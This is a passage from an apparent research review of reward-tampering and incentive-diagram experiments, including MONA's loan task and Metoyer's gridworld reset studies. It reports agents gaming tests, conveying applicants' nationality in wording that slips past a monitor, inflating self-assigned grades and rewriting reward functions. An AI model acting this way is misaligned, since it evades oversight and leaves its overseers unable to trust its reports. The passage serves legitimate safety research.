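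The researchers also instructed the model to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, so training could not have improved its performance without this instruction. They say the instruction probably affected learning in subtle ways. The researchers therefore designed the opportunity, the penalty and the weak starting point, but the agent found the repeated test and the constant answer by itself.

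### Loan decisions that depend on nationality

In the second task, the agent summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only its own summary. A monitor, also a language model, reads the summary and deducts up to 1 for references to the applicant's nationality. The designers want decisions that ignore nationality.

The applications were generated so that an agent that ignores nationality earns less reward. Each application was marked "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and a random 30% of these marks were then reversed. Nationality was set to match the final mark, with Welsh for "accept" and English for "reject". A decision earns 1 if it agrees with the final mark and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that judges by income and expenses is right 70% of the time and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while one that uses nationality can earn 1.

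Each method had five training runs. The MONA agent earned about 0.4. The ordinary agent earned much more, and the monitor deducted less than 0.002 on average. The researchers then swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the correct decision. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would now earn −1, while one that ignored it would still earn 0.4. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, and the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent's summaries had therefore conveyed nationality indirectly, in wording the monitor did not flag. Nobody had suggested this to the agent, and it had no private scratchpad for planning it.

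A mistake in another run suggests that the penalty did not teach the agent to hide its use of nationality. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned reward. The ordinary agent still did not mention it and still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began. This run therefore shows that reward for the final decision can change a summary in ways a monitor misses, even when the monitor gives the agent no reason to hide anything.

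*MONA* also tested whether the two steps worked together by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was exploiting how any copy of the model would read its summaries. Later the agent did much better than the copy, so it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than the copy could.

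MONA removes the incentive to put nationality into the summary, but not the incentive to use it if it is there. At the second step, the agent gets more reward by using any hint of nationality in the summary, however it got there. In incentive-diagram terms, the decision can have a response incentive on nationality even though the agent has no incentive to convey nationality in the summary. Filan asked why ordinary differences in wording did not give nationality away by accident. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and said that this might still happen with stronger training.

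### Approval that depends on the outcome

The researchers also tested a kind of approval that should restore the incentive. Instead of judging the summary itself, they passed it to an untrained copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent was as myopic as before, but there was now a path

summary → the copy's decision → approval

within a single step. As the diagram would lead one to expect, the agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy by nationality. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the decisions changed.

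This is one of the more informative results because the method failed once the diagram had an arrow from the outcome to the approval, even though it was still myopic. It also shows that separating the agent from its own future decisions is not enough, since the agent could still exploit a copy that was not learning and had no stake in the result.

*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer personally finished the task, but this excludes any plan the overseer could not carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action is if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. A prediction market would be riskier. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, and the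 overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the whole task and scores the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Can an agent plan for the overseer's imagination?

An overseer can also misjudge a plan before any outcome has occurred. Filan asked Lindner about an objection to myopic training that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. Suppose an agent is writing a book, and the overseer decides whether to approve the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well but fails to see that it is propaganda, the approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because each step towards it would have to look good to the overseer.

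Filan thinks the danger is greatest when the overseer foresees an attractive result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve the action, and one who also foresees the means will disapprove. An overseer could be in this position if the agent hands its work to a company or a program that is good at meeting targets, because the overseer can predict that it will meet the target but not how. Lindner said that approval of this kind brings the outcome reward back into the present step, and that he did not have a general way to avoid this.

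Each step must be short enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For very capable systems, this limit could be severe, and the right length is uncertain.

There is also no theorem that a myopic agent will avoid long exploits. The first move of an exploit might look good for unrelated reasons, and the agent could then complete the rest within its horizon. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for exploits.

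### What short-sightedness costs

MONA can do better than the overseer. If the approval equals the long-run value of each action under an expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's, because it chooses the action with the highest such value in each state. If the approval uses the values of the best possible policy, MONA earns the maximum reward. But when the reward is flawed, the policy that earns the maximum exploits the flaw. An overseer who valued camera positions by the reward the agent actually receives would approve of blocking the camera.

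The drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. The researchers' example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubts that this is a clear case, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the proposal and expects such a program could become significantly superhuman, because people can often recognize good ideas they would not have had. In 2025 the DeepMind researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring.

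### An experiment that did not work and an extension

The researchers also tried a fourth task, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could pay more than its rival in half of the auctions, so together they would earn most by taking turns to win at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did, but under both methods they went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had two learners and much longer episodes. Because the ordinary agents did not end up colluding despite the incentive to do so, the experiment could not show whether MONA removes that incentive.

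To explore where approval comes from, Heath replaced the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with scores from classifiers, simple models trained on examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with adjusted probabilities, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

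That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also had to learn what a hack looks like, although MONA is meant to protect against hacks that the overseer cannot recognize.

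## Agents that can top up their own reward: predictions registered before training

In the DeepMind researchers' auction experiment, agents did not act on an incentive their reward gave them. Chase J. Metoyer reports the opposite mismatch in two preprints from November 2026. The reward in these experiments favours doing the task, but agents that could also top up part of their reward directly mostly failed to learn the task. Metoyer wrote down predictions before training, so readers can count the ones that failed. Neither preprint uses causal influence diagrams, and neither appears to have been peer reviewed.

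### A reward with a ceiling

*Satisfied, Not Solving* tests the idea that a reward is safe from exploitation if an agent can get only a limited amount of it. *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) finds a model for such rewards in biology. The more an animal eats, the less rewarding eating becomes, until it is unpleasant, so the animal has no reason to eat forever.

Metoyer's agents have three needs: to see new parts of the grid, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new part of the grid lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door resets the corresponding need to 0. The *drive* D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The satisfaction reward at each step is the decrease in D, so it is negative when D rises.

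Over an episode of T steps with discount factor γ, these rewards add up to

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t - \gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

The drive is never negative, so G cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75. An agent that repeatedly relieves the same need only recovers the reward it lost while the need was growing.

The main task, DoorKey, comes from MiniGrid, a standard collection of gridworlds. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and it earns a separate reward for reaching the goal. One of its seven actions, "done", normally has no effect. In the tampering runs, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. The ceiling of 0.75 still holds, because zero is an ordinary level for a need.

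### What the graph and the optimal policy predict

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the second preprint, classes such a reset as tampering with the information that the reward function receives, which Everitt and colleagues distinguish from changing the reward function itself. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

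With later actions held fixed, a diagram of Metoyer's agent would have three kinds of path from action to reward:

- task: action → position → goal reward
- intended relief: action → key or door → needs → satisfaction reward
- reset: action → needs → satisfaction reward

The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive over the needs. It would also admit one without the reset, because the agent is supposed to relieve its needs by picking up the key and opening the door. A diagram with a separate node for the reset would distinguish the two cases but still could not show how much the reset is worth.

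Metoyer computed the optimal policy for a smaller grid with two of the three needs. When needs grow by 1/160 per step, the optimal agent presses the reset once, at the start, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. When they grow by 1/40, it presses at the start and again just before the goal, which it reaches in 13 steps. The second press is worthwhile because the last term of the formula penalizes needs that remain at the end, and at the faster rate, avoiding this penalty outweighs the extra step.

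The optimal agent has an incentive to press the reset, but it is tiny. At the slower rate, a penalty of 0.0114 per press would be enough to stop the agent from pressing it. After the experiments, Metoyer also checked 200 layouts of the full-sized grid. On every layout, the best routes to the goal returned at least 1.462 in total, nearly twice the most an agent could earn from satisfaction alone.

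In other experiments, this kind of tampering is the better strategy. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, set out conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats doing the task. They then trained two language models whose reward was determined by the grades they gave themselves, and the models inflated their grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate. An agent that does this is optimizing its reward successfully, whereas Metoyer's agents would have earned more by doing the task.

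### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained agents with PPO for 2 million steps per run, with 20 runs per setting. PPO normally rescales its estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected, so that they have the same spread in every small batch of experience. Metoyer trained agents with and without this normalization. The last two columns show how often agents chose "done" near the end of training. An agent acting at random would choose it on 14.3% of steps.

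| Growth of needs | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset | "Done" without reset | "Done" with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.9% | 18.9% |

In KeyCorridor, a second MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, all 20 runs without the reset succeeded, and none with the reset did. Metoyer had predicted 6 successes with the reset.

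The agents met the registered definition of tampering in all 80 DoorKey runs with the reset. But this definition required only a few presses per episode, and the failing agents' episodes lasted more than 600 steps. An agent acting at random would press about 91 times in 640 steps. The trained agents pressed less often than a random agent would at the slower growth rate and more often at the faster one.

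The agents' policies stayed close to random overall, with an entropy of 1.84 to 1.94 where the maximum for seven actions is 1.95, so the agents had not learned to press the reset constantly. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of them. Metoyer concludes that PPO fails to learn the task and that its rate of pressing the reset adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

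Most of these agents never learned the task. All but one of the 80 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success declined.

### Why training misses the optimum

Of the five links between a graph and behaviour, the last one failed, because training did not find the best policy. Metoyer offers an explanation but does not test it. The explanation starts from the observation that an agent acting at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the satisfaction reward before it has learned anything.

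Metoyer did not measure a random agent, but one can estimate its return from the formula for G. With γ = 0.99 and needs growing by 1/160, an agent that presses at random on about one step in seven loses about 0.05 before its first press and about 0.01 afterwards. It would collect about 0.69 of the possible 0.75. The trained agents at this growth rate collected 0.69 to 0.71, so 2 million steps of training had barely raised their return above the estimate for a random agent.

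The reset also removes the guidance that the satisfaction reward was meant to give. Without a reset, the agent earns at least 0.25 the first time it picks up the key, because its need to pick things up falls from 0.5 or more to zero. Seven steps after a reset, that need is only 7/160, and picking up the key earns 0.002. The agent can then learn little from the satisfaction reward except when to press.

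Lost guidance could explain the results without normalization, where agents with only the goal reward also failed in all 20 runs. It cannot explain the results with normalization, where agents with only the goal reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs and agents with the satisfaction reward and the reset solved it in 1 of 20. In that setting, a satisfaction signal that the agent could fill itself was worse than none. Metoyer suggests that normalization may have contributed. Every press brings some relief at once, while an agent that acts nearly at random seldom reaches the goal. The frequent small rewards might then set the scale for each batch and outweigh the rare large one.

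Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also found agents settling for low-reward strategies, this time in text versions of AI safety gridworlds. In Boat Race, agents earn reward on arrow tiles and are meant to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the game and no description of its rewards, got stuck stepping on and off a single tile. It earned 9.4 on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1. Smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on several of these games settled into strategies that gave immediate reward before they had tried safer ones. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, hardly committed to a strategy at all. In both cases, knowing the best policy would not have been enough to predict the behaviour.

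### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged agents for each press, at the slower growth rate and with normalization:

| Price per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The computed threshold of 0.0114 lies between the second and third penalties for pressing, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the optimal agent still presses once and then goes to the goal, but the trained agents kept pressing throughout long episodes and mostly failed. At 0.1, the optimal agent never presses, and the trained agents nearly stopped pressing and all learned the task, though more slowly than agents without a reset.

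This fits the asymmetry between the two kinds of prediction. The optimal policy predicted agents' behavior well when pressing no longer gave a net gain in reward, but poorly when pressing gave even a slight gain, because it did not show that the reset would make them fail at the task. Metoyer did not test any penalties for pressing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the recovery may not begin exactly at the threshold. The threshold may also be higher in the full task, where the first press relieves three needs instead of two.

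### Which predictions failed

After an exploratory first round, Metoyer registered predictions for four more rounds of experiments. The results supported 14 of the 23 hypotheses. With a tampering penalty of 0.1, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep tampering and only 3 to solve the task, but 7 kept tampering and all 20 solved it. He also wrongly predicted that normalization would increase tampering.

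The earliest failed prediction was about how often agents would use an exploit that needs no reset. Some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pickup relieves the need to pick things up. At the faster growth rate with normalization, only 11 of the 20 agents without a reset solved the task, because the other 9 fell into this loop. Metoyer devised a formula for how tempting the loop should be, based on how much drive it saves and how heavily the satisfaction reward counts. Lowering the discount factor cut the calculated temptation from 0.76 to 0.28, so at most 2 agents in 10 should have looped, but 7 in 10 did, as many as before. When Metoyer slowed the growth of the needs and raised the weight of the reward to bring the temptation back to 0.76, no agent looped.

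Readers have to rely partly on Metoyer's word for when he registered the predictions. From the third round on, he recorded a hash of each prediction file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can check that a file matches its published hash, but they can't verify when he wrote it, because he did not make the files or hashes public at the time.

### A reward found by search

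Metoyer posted the protocol for *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* in a public, timestamped repository before the experiments it governed. An automated search, rather than a designer, produced the study's satisfaction reward. Each candidate reward covered four events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or similar object. The search varied how much each event counted, how far the event relieved the corresponding need, and how quickly that need returned. It tried 120 candidates at random and another 120 with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples new candidates near the best earlier ones.

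The reward chosen from the CMA-ES candidates helped agents learn, including on a task that the search did not use. Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward on DoorKey, with and without a free reset that was absent during the search.

The protocol's rule for this test was to predict that learning would collapse if emptying all the needs at the start of an episode earned positive reward. Each need starts at 0.5, so emptying it earns a quarter of its weight. The four weights add up to 2.558, so emptying all four needs earns about 0.64. This rule is closer to an incentive analysis than anything else in the two preprints, and it uses the numbers that a graph leaves out. But Metoyer applied it to only one reward, so the test cannot show whether agents would have kept learning under a reward that penalized emptying the needs.

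Learning did collapse. The average success rate over all of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with only the goal reward had averaged 0.286, though in runs with different random seeds. The reset raised the satisfaction reward per episode only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637, while the agents lost most of the reward for reaching the goal.

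The protocol also set two conditions for calling the result "wireheading-like", a term for agents that stimulate their own reward signal instead of doing their task. Learning had to fall, and agents had to press the reset more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer considers the second one weak because any agent that fails for long enough will meet it. Near the end of training, the agents pressed the reset about 39 times per episode, but this was only 7.9% of their steps, below the 14.3% expected by chance. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in learning, not the label, as the main evidence. The fall shows that the reset harmed training, but not that the agents had learned to prefer pressing it to reaching the goal.

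## What agreement shows when the environment was built to match the diagram

Metoyer added the free reset to his gridworlds himself, worked out what pressing it was worth, and then trained agents to see whether they would press it. In most tests of incentive diagrams, the same people likewise make the prediction and build the environment that tests it. The table compares the main experiments. Its fourth column names the link between graph and behaviour that could most easily have failed in each one. There are five such links: the *graph* has to fit the environment, the algorithm has to optimize the assumed *objective*, the *theorem* has to apply, the *numbers* have to make the incentive matter, and *training* has to find the best policy.

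| Experiment | Who built the environment | Source of the unwanted behaviour | Link most at risk | Result that would have counted against the prediction | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated oversight, Langlois and Everitt | The same researchers | Coded rule | Objective | Virtual Sarsa chooses Sim | No |
| Off switch and whisky, Langlois and Everitt | Leike and colleagues, including Everitt | Coded rule | Objective | Virtual Sarsa disables the switch or avoids the whisky | No, apart from some unstable runs |
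| Unit tests for myopia, Krueger and colleagues | The same researchers | Coded rule | Objective | Learners with γ = 0 mostly cooperate | Yes |
| Unlock Door, Uesato and colleagues | The same team | Simulated physics | Graph | Decoupled agents tamper more than the agent with secure reward | Not with policy gradients, perhaps with Q-learning |
| Barging, Farquhar and colleagues | The same researchers | Coded rule | None, since the result follows from the payoffs | The agent barges to clear the path | No |
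| Deception games, Sahbane and colleagues | The same researchers | Coded rule | Training, slightly | The path-specific agent deceives | No |
| News recommender with a new score, Farquhar and colleagues | Krueger and colleagues | Coded rule | Numbers | Users' interests drift as fast as before | No |
| Polarizing recommender, Kasirzadeh and Evans | The same researchers | Coded rule | Training | The recommender takes the same detour with centrists | No |
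| Camera Dropbox, *MONA* | The same researchers, after a toy model by Armstrong | Coded camera, which agents block by ordinary moves | Training | A myopic agent with accurate approval blocks the camera | No |
| Loan decisions, *MONA* | The same researchers | Opportunity written in, method found by the agent | Objective | A myopic agent's decisions follow nationality | No |
| DoorKey with a reset, Metoyer | MiniGrid's developers, with Metoyer's reset | Coded action | Training | Agents keep pressing a reset that is worth little, and fail the task | Yes |

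The news recommender was the only experiment in which researchers tested a prediction in an environment built by people unconnected to them, and they knew how that environment worked when they chose it. Unlock Door was the only one in which tampering came entirely from general rules about how objects move. In most of the other experiments, the graph could hardly have been wrong, because programmers wrote the effects it shows into the environment. For example, if the code raises the reward when a button is pressed, an arrow from button to reward is correct by construction.

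### The charge of circularity

Suppose a researcher draws a graph with a path from an agent's action through its reward function to its reward. She builds a gridworld with exactly those causal links and sets the rewards so that tampering yields ten times as much as working. Then she trains an agent with Q-learning, which provably converges to the best policy in a small grid if it keeps trying every action in every state. The agent tampers. When she removes that path from the training objective, the agent works. Both results follow from the code, the rewards and the convergence theorem, so she could have derived them without training an agent. If a run had come out differently, she would have looked for a bug or trained for longer.

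A prediction of no incentive is even less likely to fail in an environment built to match the diagram, because if the code lacks the causal link, the incentive is absent for every policy, good or bad, and for every value of the random noise.

Everitt and colleagues list two limitations of their method that do not arise in a gridworld: the analyst has to know the causal relationships, and causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. They think the first is less serious than it sounds, because many of the relationships follow from how designers set up the agent and its objective. That is true of whether a recommender's reward counts clicks, but much less true of how a reader's opinions respond to a year of recommended articles. In a gridworld the designer knows every relationship and none of them changes, so success there is no evidence that the method works when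 relationships are unknown or changing.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about computer simulations in general. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) argues that simulations that use random numbers, as a training run does whenever the agent explores, produce knowledge only by inference from the assumptions built into them. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) argues that one can reconstruct computer simulations as arguments that fully capture what we can learn from the simulations. On this view, a gridworld experiment is a long calculation. Its result may still surprise the person who set it up, since nobody sees all the consequences of their own assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions hold anywhere else.

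Other philosophers give simulation more credit. Wendy Parker's *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009) treats a simulation study as an experiment on a physical system, the programmed computer. Whether the results apply to another system then depends on whether the two are alike in the relevant respects. Eric Winsberg uses a broad definition of simulation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, that includes choosing a model, running it, studying the output, and justifying conclusions about the real system. By that definition, a study of simulated news readers is incomplete until someone gives a reason to think real readers respond similarly.

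A training run can directly test a claim about a learning algorithm, even in an artificial game. Krueger and colleagues did this when they trained actual Q-learning agents on their version of the prisoner's dilemma. When the claim is about users or supervisors, code stands in for the people, and the run only shows what follows from the researcher's assumptions about them. The polarizing recommender involves both kinds of claim. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that Q-learning can learn to give up clicks early in an episode to get more of them later. But this strategy polarizes left-wing users because of the rule they wrote for how those users change.

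### A test that is hard to fail

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's account of evidence makes the worry more precise. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, which means that the data agree with the claim and that the test would very likely have produced worse agreement if the claim were false.

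How severely an experiment tests a claim depends partly on the claim. In simulated oversight, Virtual Sarsa chose Real in all 100 runs, although the on-policy explanation predicted Sim. This is a severe test of the narrow claim that the objective matters and the on-policy label doesn't. It is not a severe test of the wider claim that incentive diagrams can predict the behaviour of systems whose causal structure nobody has written down. Langlois and Everitt wrote the supervisor themselves, so all 100 runs would have come out the same even if the wider claim were false.

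A short calculation shows how little a match can be worth. Let H be the hypothesis that incentive diagrams reliably predict how trained agents behave, including in systems that nobody built from a diagram, and suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in H. In an environment built from the diagram, a match is likely either way: say 98% if H is true and 90% if it is false. After seeing a match, the reader's confidence should be

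$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52$$

The prediction is less likely to be right by default in an environment that other people wrote for other purposes. Suppose a match there has a probability of 85% if H is true and 30% if H is false.

| Environment | Confidence in H after a match | Confidence in H after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the diagram | 52% | 17% |
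| Written by others | 74% | 18% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact values. Each match in a built environment multiplies the odds on H by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while a match in the independent one multiplies them by about 2.8. It would take 13 matches in built environments to raise the odds on H more than a single independent match does. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation treats the 13 experiments as separate evidence, and overlapping groups of researchers working on similar gridworlds probably share blind spots.

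A mismatch, by contrast, lowers confidence about as much in an environment built to match the diagram as in an independent one, because a method that fails in an environment made to suit it is unlikely to do better elsewhere. This holds only if the experimenter has ruled out bugs and insufficient training. If either could easily have caused the mismatch, a mismatch is fairly likely even when H is true, and should lower the reader's confidence much less.

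### Surprises in built environments

Built environments can still surprise the people who write them, so the charge of circularity is not wholly right. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation in learners with a discount factor of zero, and Metoyer found that a nearly worthless reset could stop agents from learning their task. Uesato and colleagues found that decoupled Q-learning without its correction usually learned to tamper, even though the agent's query had no effect on the corruption.

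Uesato and colleagues call the cause *confounding*. The agent's policy is a common cause of the action it takes and the query it submits. At any one moment the two are independent, but the policy changes during training, so over the whole of training they are correlated. Suppose that in half of training the agent tampers 95% of the time, and in the other half 5% of the time, and that it picks its queries at the same rates. With the payoffs of the two-action example (approval of 1 for working and 0 for tampering, plus 10 whenever the agent tampers), the averages are:

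| Part of training | Average feedback on queries about tampering | Average feedback on queries about working |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mostly tampers | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Agent mostly works | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both halves together | 9.05 | 1.95 |

Working is better by 1 in each half, but tampering looks better by about 7 overall because the agent asks about tampering mostly at times when it is also tampering. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The importance-sampling correction weights both halves equally for each query, so the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for working, which recovers the true difference of 1.

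The diagram of a single step was correct here, but the learner mistook a correlation created by its own changing policy for an effect of the query. A researcher could draw a larger diagram that includes the history of training, but only after suspecting the problem.

These surprises came from the objective or from training, the two links where the experimenters did not control the outcome, and none came from the environment's graph, which they had written. The charge of circularity therefore mostly holds for the graph but is mostly wrong about the algorithm. Larger systems may produce more surprises, because deep reinforcement learning commonly has features that most small gridworld experiments lack. Uesato and colleagues list some that make it hard to say what an algorithm optimizes, including several loss functions at once, auxiliary tasks, and outer optimizers that work on a different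 time-scale with a different measure of success.

Such experiments are still useful as unit tests, where a failure is more informative than a pass. *REALab* gives several reasons why a pass there would be weak evidence. The blocks allow fewer kinds of tampering than most real feedback systems do. Keeping an agent away from a pair of blocks is also easier than keeping an assistant from influencing its user. And in many real tasks, what an agent needs to know to do the task also helps it tamper. An assistant that learns to predict how its user will react to a message has learned much of what it would need to influence the user's ratings. In REALab, by contrast, an agent can collect apples without learning that the blocks move.

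### What tampering and its absence can show

Tampering by an agent is not evidence for a graph that merely admits tampering, because the graph would also have been consistent with no tampering. Behaviour can contradict a graph only where the graph lacks an arrow. A graph with every arrow that the order of events permits admits an incentive over anything the agent can influence before its reward arrives, so no behaviour could contradict it.

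Tampering is also consistent with many different graphs. In the two-step job, an agent might rewire the display because this changes the reward function in force, or because it changes the reading directly. Protecting only the reward function would solve the problem in the first case but not the second. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to hold the reward function fixed and see whether the agent still rewires the display. *The Reasons that Agents Act* turns this idea into a behavioural test, which is one way to distinguish a means from a side effect.

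Absence of tampering is ambiguous too, because the agent may never have come across the opportunity. Suppose tampering requires one particular sequence of ten moves, with four possible moves each time. A random sequence has about a one in a million chance of being the right one, so an agent that tries 100,000 random sequences has only a 9% chance of ever tampering. In the other 91% of training runs, it would have no experience of tampering to learn from, however large the reward, and the absence of tampering would be almost no evidence about its incentives.

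*REALab* reports having to tune the distance between the blocks and the apples because of this problem. For the standard agent, it is fair to complain that the experiment was adjusted until it gave the expected result, and the agent's 78% tampering rate is poor evidence of how often tampering would arise in an untuned environment. But the same adjustment makes the result for the decoupled agents more convincing. The standard agent serves as a positive control because its behaviour shows that exploration could find the blocks, which makes it harder to attribute the decoupled agents' restraint to a failure to find them.

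The DeepMind researchers also started some Camera Dropbox runs from a policy that already used the exploit. More experiments could include such a run, since it requires only one extra starting policy.

When the theory gives no clear prediction, neither result is evidence for it. An agent that learns by imitation in *REALab* could in principle make its demonstrator easier to copy by fixing the register at a constant value. The researchers did not know whether to expect the learning rule to favour this. The agent left the blocks alone, which does not support any particular diagram.

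### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a problem that would remain even if outsiders wrote every environment. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, reward determines how training changes the network's parameters, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. Turner argues that a network trained this way will not, in general, come to value reward itself. If so, one can't infer what a trained agent will do from the reward-maximizing policy, which is where incentive analysis normally starts.

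He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent might come to care about getting rubbish into bins. If the agent has never pressed the button itself, training has never reinforced pressing it. The agent might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change what it pursues later.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* recounts experiments that support part of this. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents trained on it learned to run to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not determine which the agent would learn. When researchers varied the coin's position in training, the agents learned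 to go for it.

Defenders of incentive analysis can accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and training can favour tampering even if the finished network does not want reward. In Unlock Door, exploring agents moved a block, the reading went up, and the update made the move more likely, as Turner's account predicts. In small grids with a separate estimate for every state and action, the convergence proofs also establish which policy Q-learning ends up with, however one interprets what the agent values.

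Uesato and colleagues had allowed for a similar worry two years earlier by defining incentives without assuming a utility function. They added that it may be desirable to go further and analyse the trained models themselves, if researchers can find a way.

Turner's objection weakens predictions of tampering more than predictions of no tampering. On either account, if training never credits an action with the reward gained through some path, it can't reinforce the action for gaining that reward. The agent could still tamper after training for some other reason. Uesato and colleagues say that if designers prevent all tampering during training, whether the agent would tamper later depends on how it generalizes, which their theory doesn't cover.

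The two views make different predictions when a capable agent meets a chance to tamper that it has never used before. If training has made it pursue reward as such, it should take the chance. If training has only strengthened particular habits, it may well not. Agents that store a separate value for each state can't be used to test this, because they have no learned values for states they haven't visited, so language models are better subjects. The models in the experiment by Denison and colleagues rewrote their own reward function less than one percent of the time. That is too rare to suggest that they had come to pursue reward in general, but some of what they had learned evidently carried over.

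### Letting someone else write the world

The most direct remedy for circularity is to have different people design the environment and the agent. *REALab* distinguishes an environment designer, who sets the task, from an agent designer, who chooses the feedback and the learning algorithm. It also describes a stricter arrangement in which the environment designer supplies a class of tasks. The agent designer must find one design that does well on all of them, and the agent can learn which task it faces only from its feedback. In the published experiments, however, the same team took both roles.

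The same idea would work for diagrams. One group could write an environment and withhold its reward values, while a second group drew the graph from a plain description. The test could then show that the graph was wrong, which hardly any of the experiments in the table could do. It would also show how often competent people draw different graphs of the same system.

Researchers could also publish the diagram before they train anything. Of the experiments in the table, only Metoyer's come with a written record of earlier predictions, and he did not use causal influence diagrams. The record is informative because the results failed to support 9 of his 23 hypotheses. Without such a record, readers see only the explanations that fit the results. This matters especially for incentive diagrams because they are easy to repair. After population-based training had made myopic learners cooperate, anyone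 could add the outer loop to the diagram and find the missing path. The repaired diagram is correct, but that result cannot test it because the diagram was drawn to explain the result. A useful record would list the arrows the researchers had left out, everything that selects or updates the agent, and the expected size of the effect.

Every such experiment also needs a baseline, and the right one depends on the claim. *REALab* concedes that it has no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback intact, and recommends comparing agent designs. Comparison with a random policy shows whether training made the behaviour more common. By that measure, the agents in Metoyer's second preprint had not learned to seek out the reset, since they pressed it less often than chance. Comparison with an agent that gets the same task without the incentive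 shows how much of the behaviour is accidental, as the agent with secure reward did in Unlock Door. A random policy would be a poor baseline there, since an agent that walks around collecting apples will bump into blocks at a different rate from one that moves at random.

### Changing what a shortcut is worth

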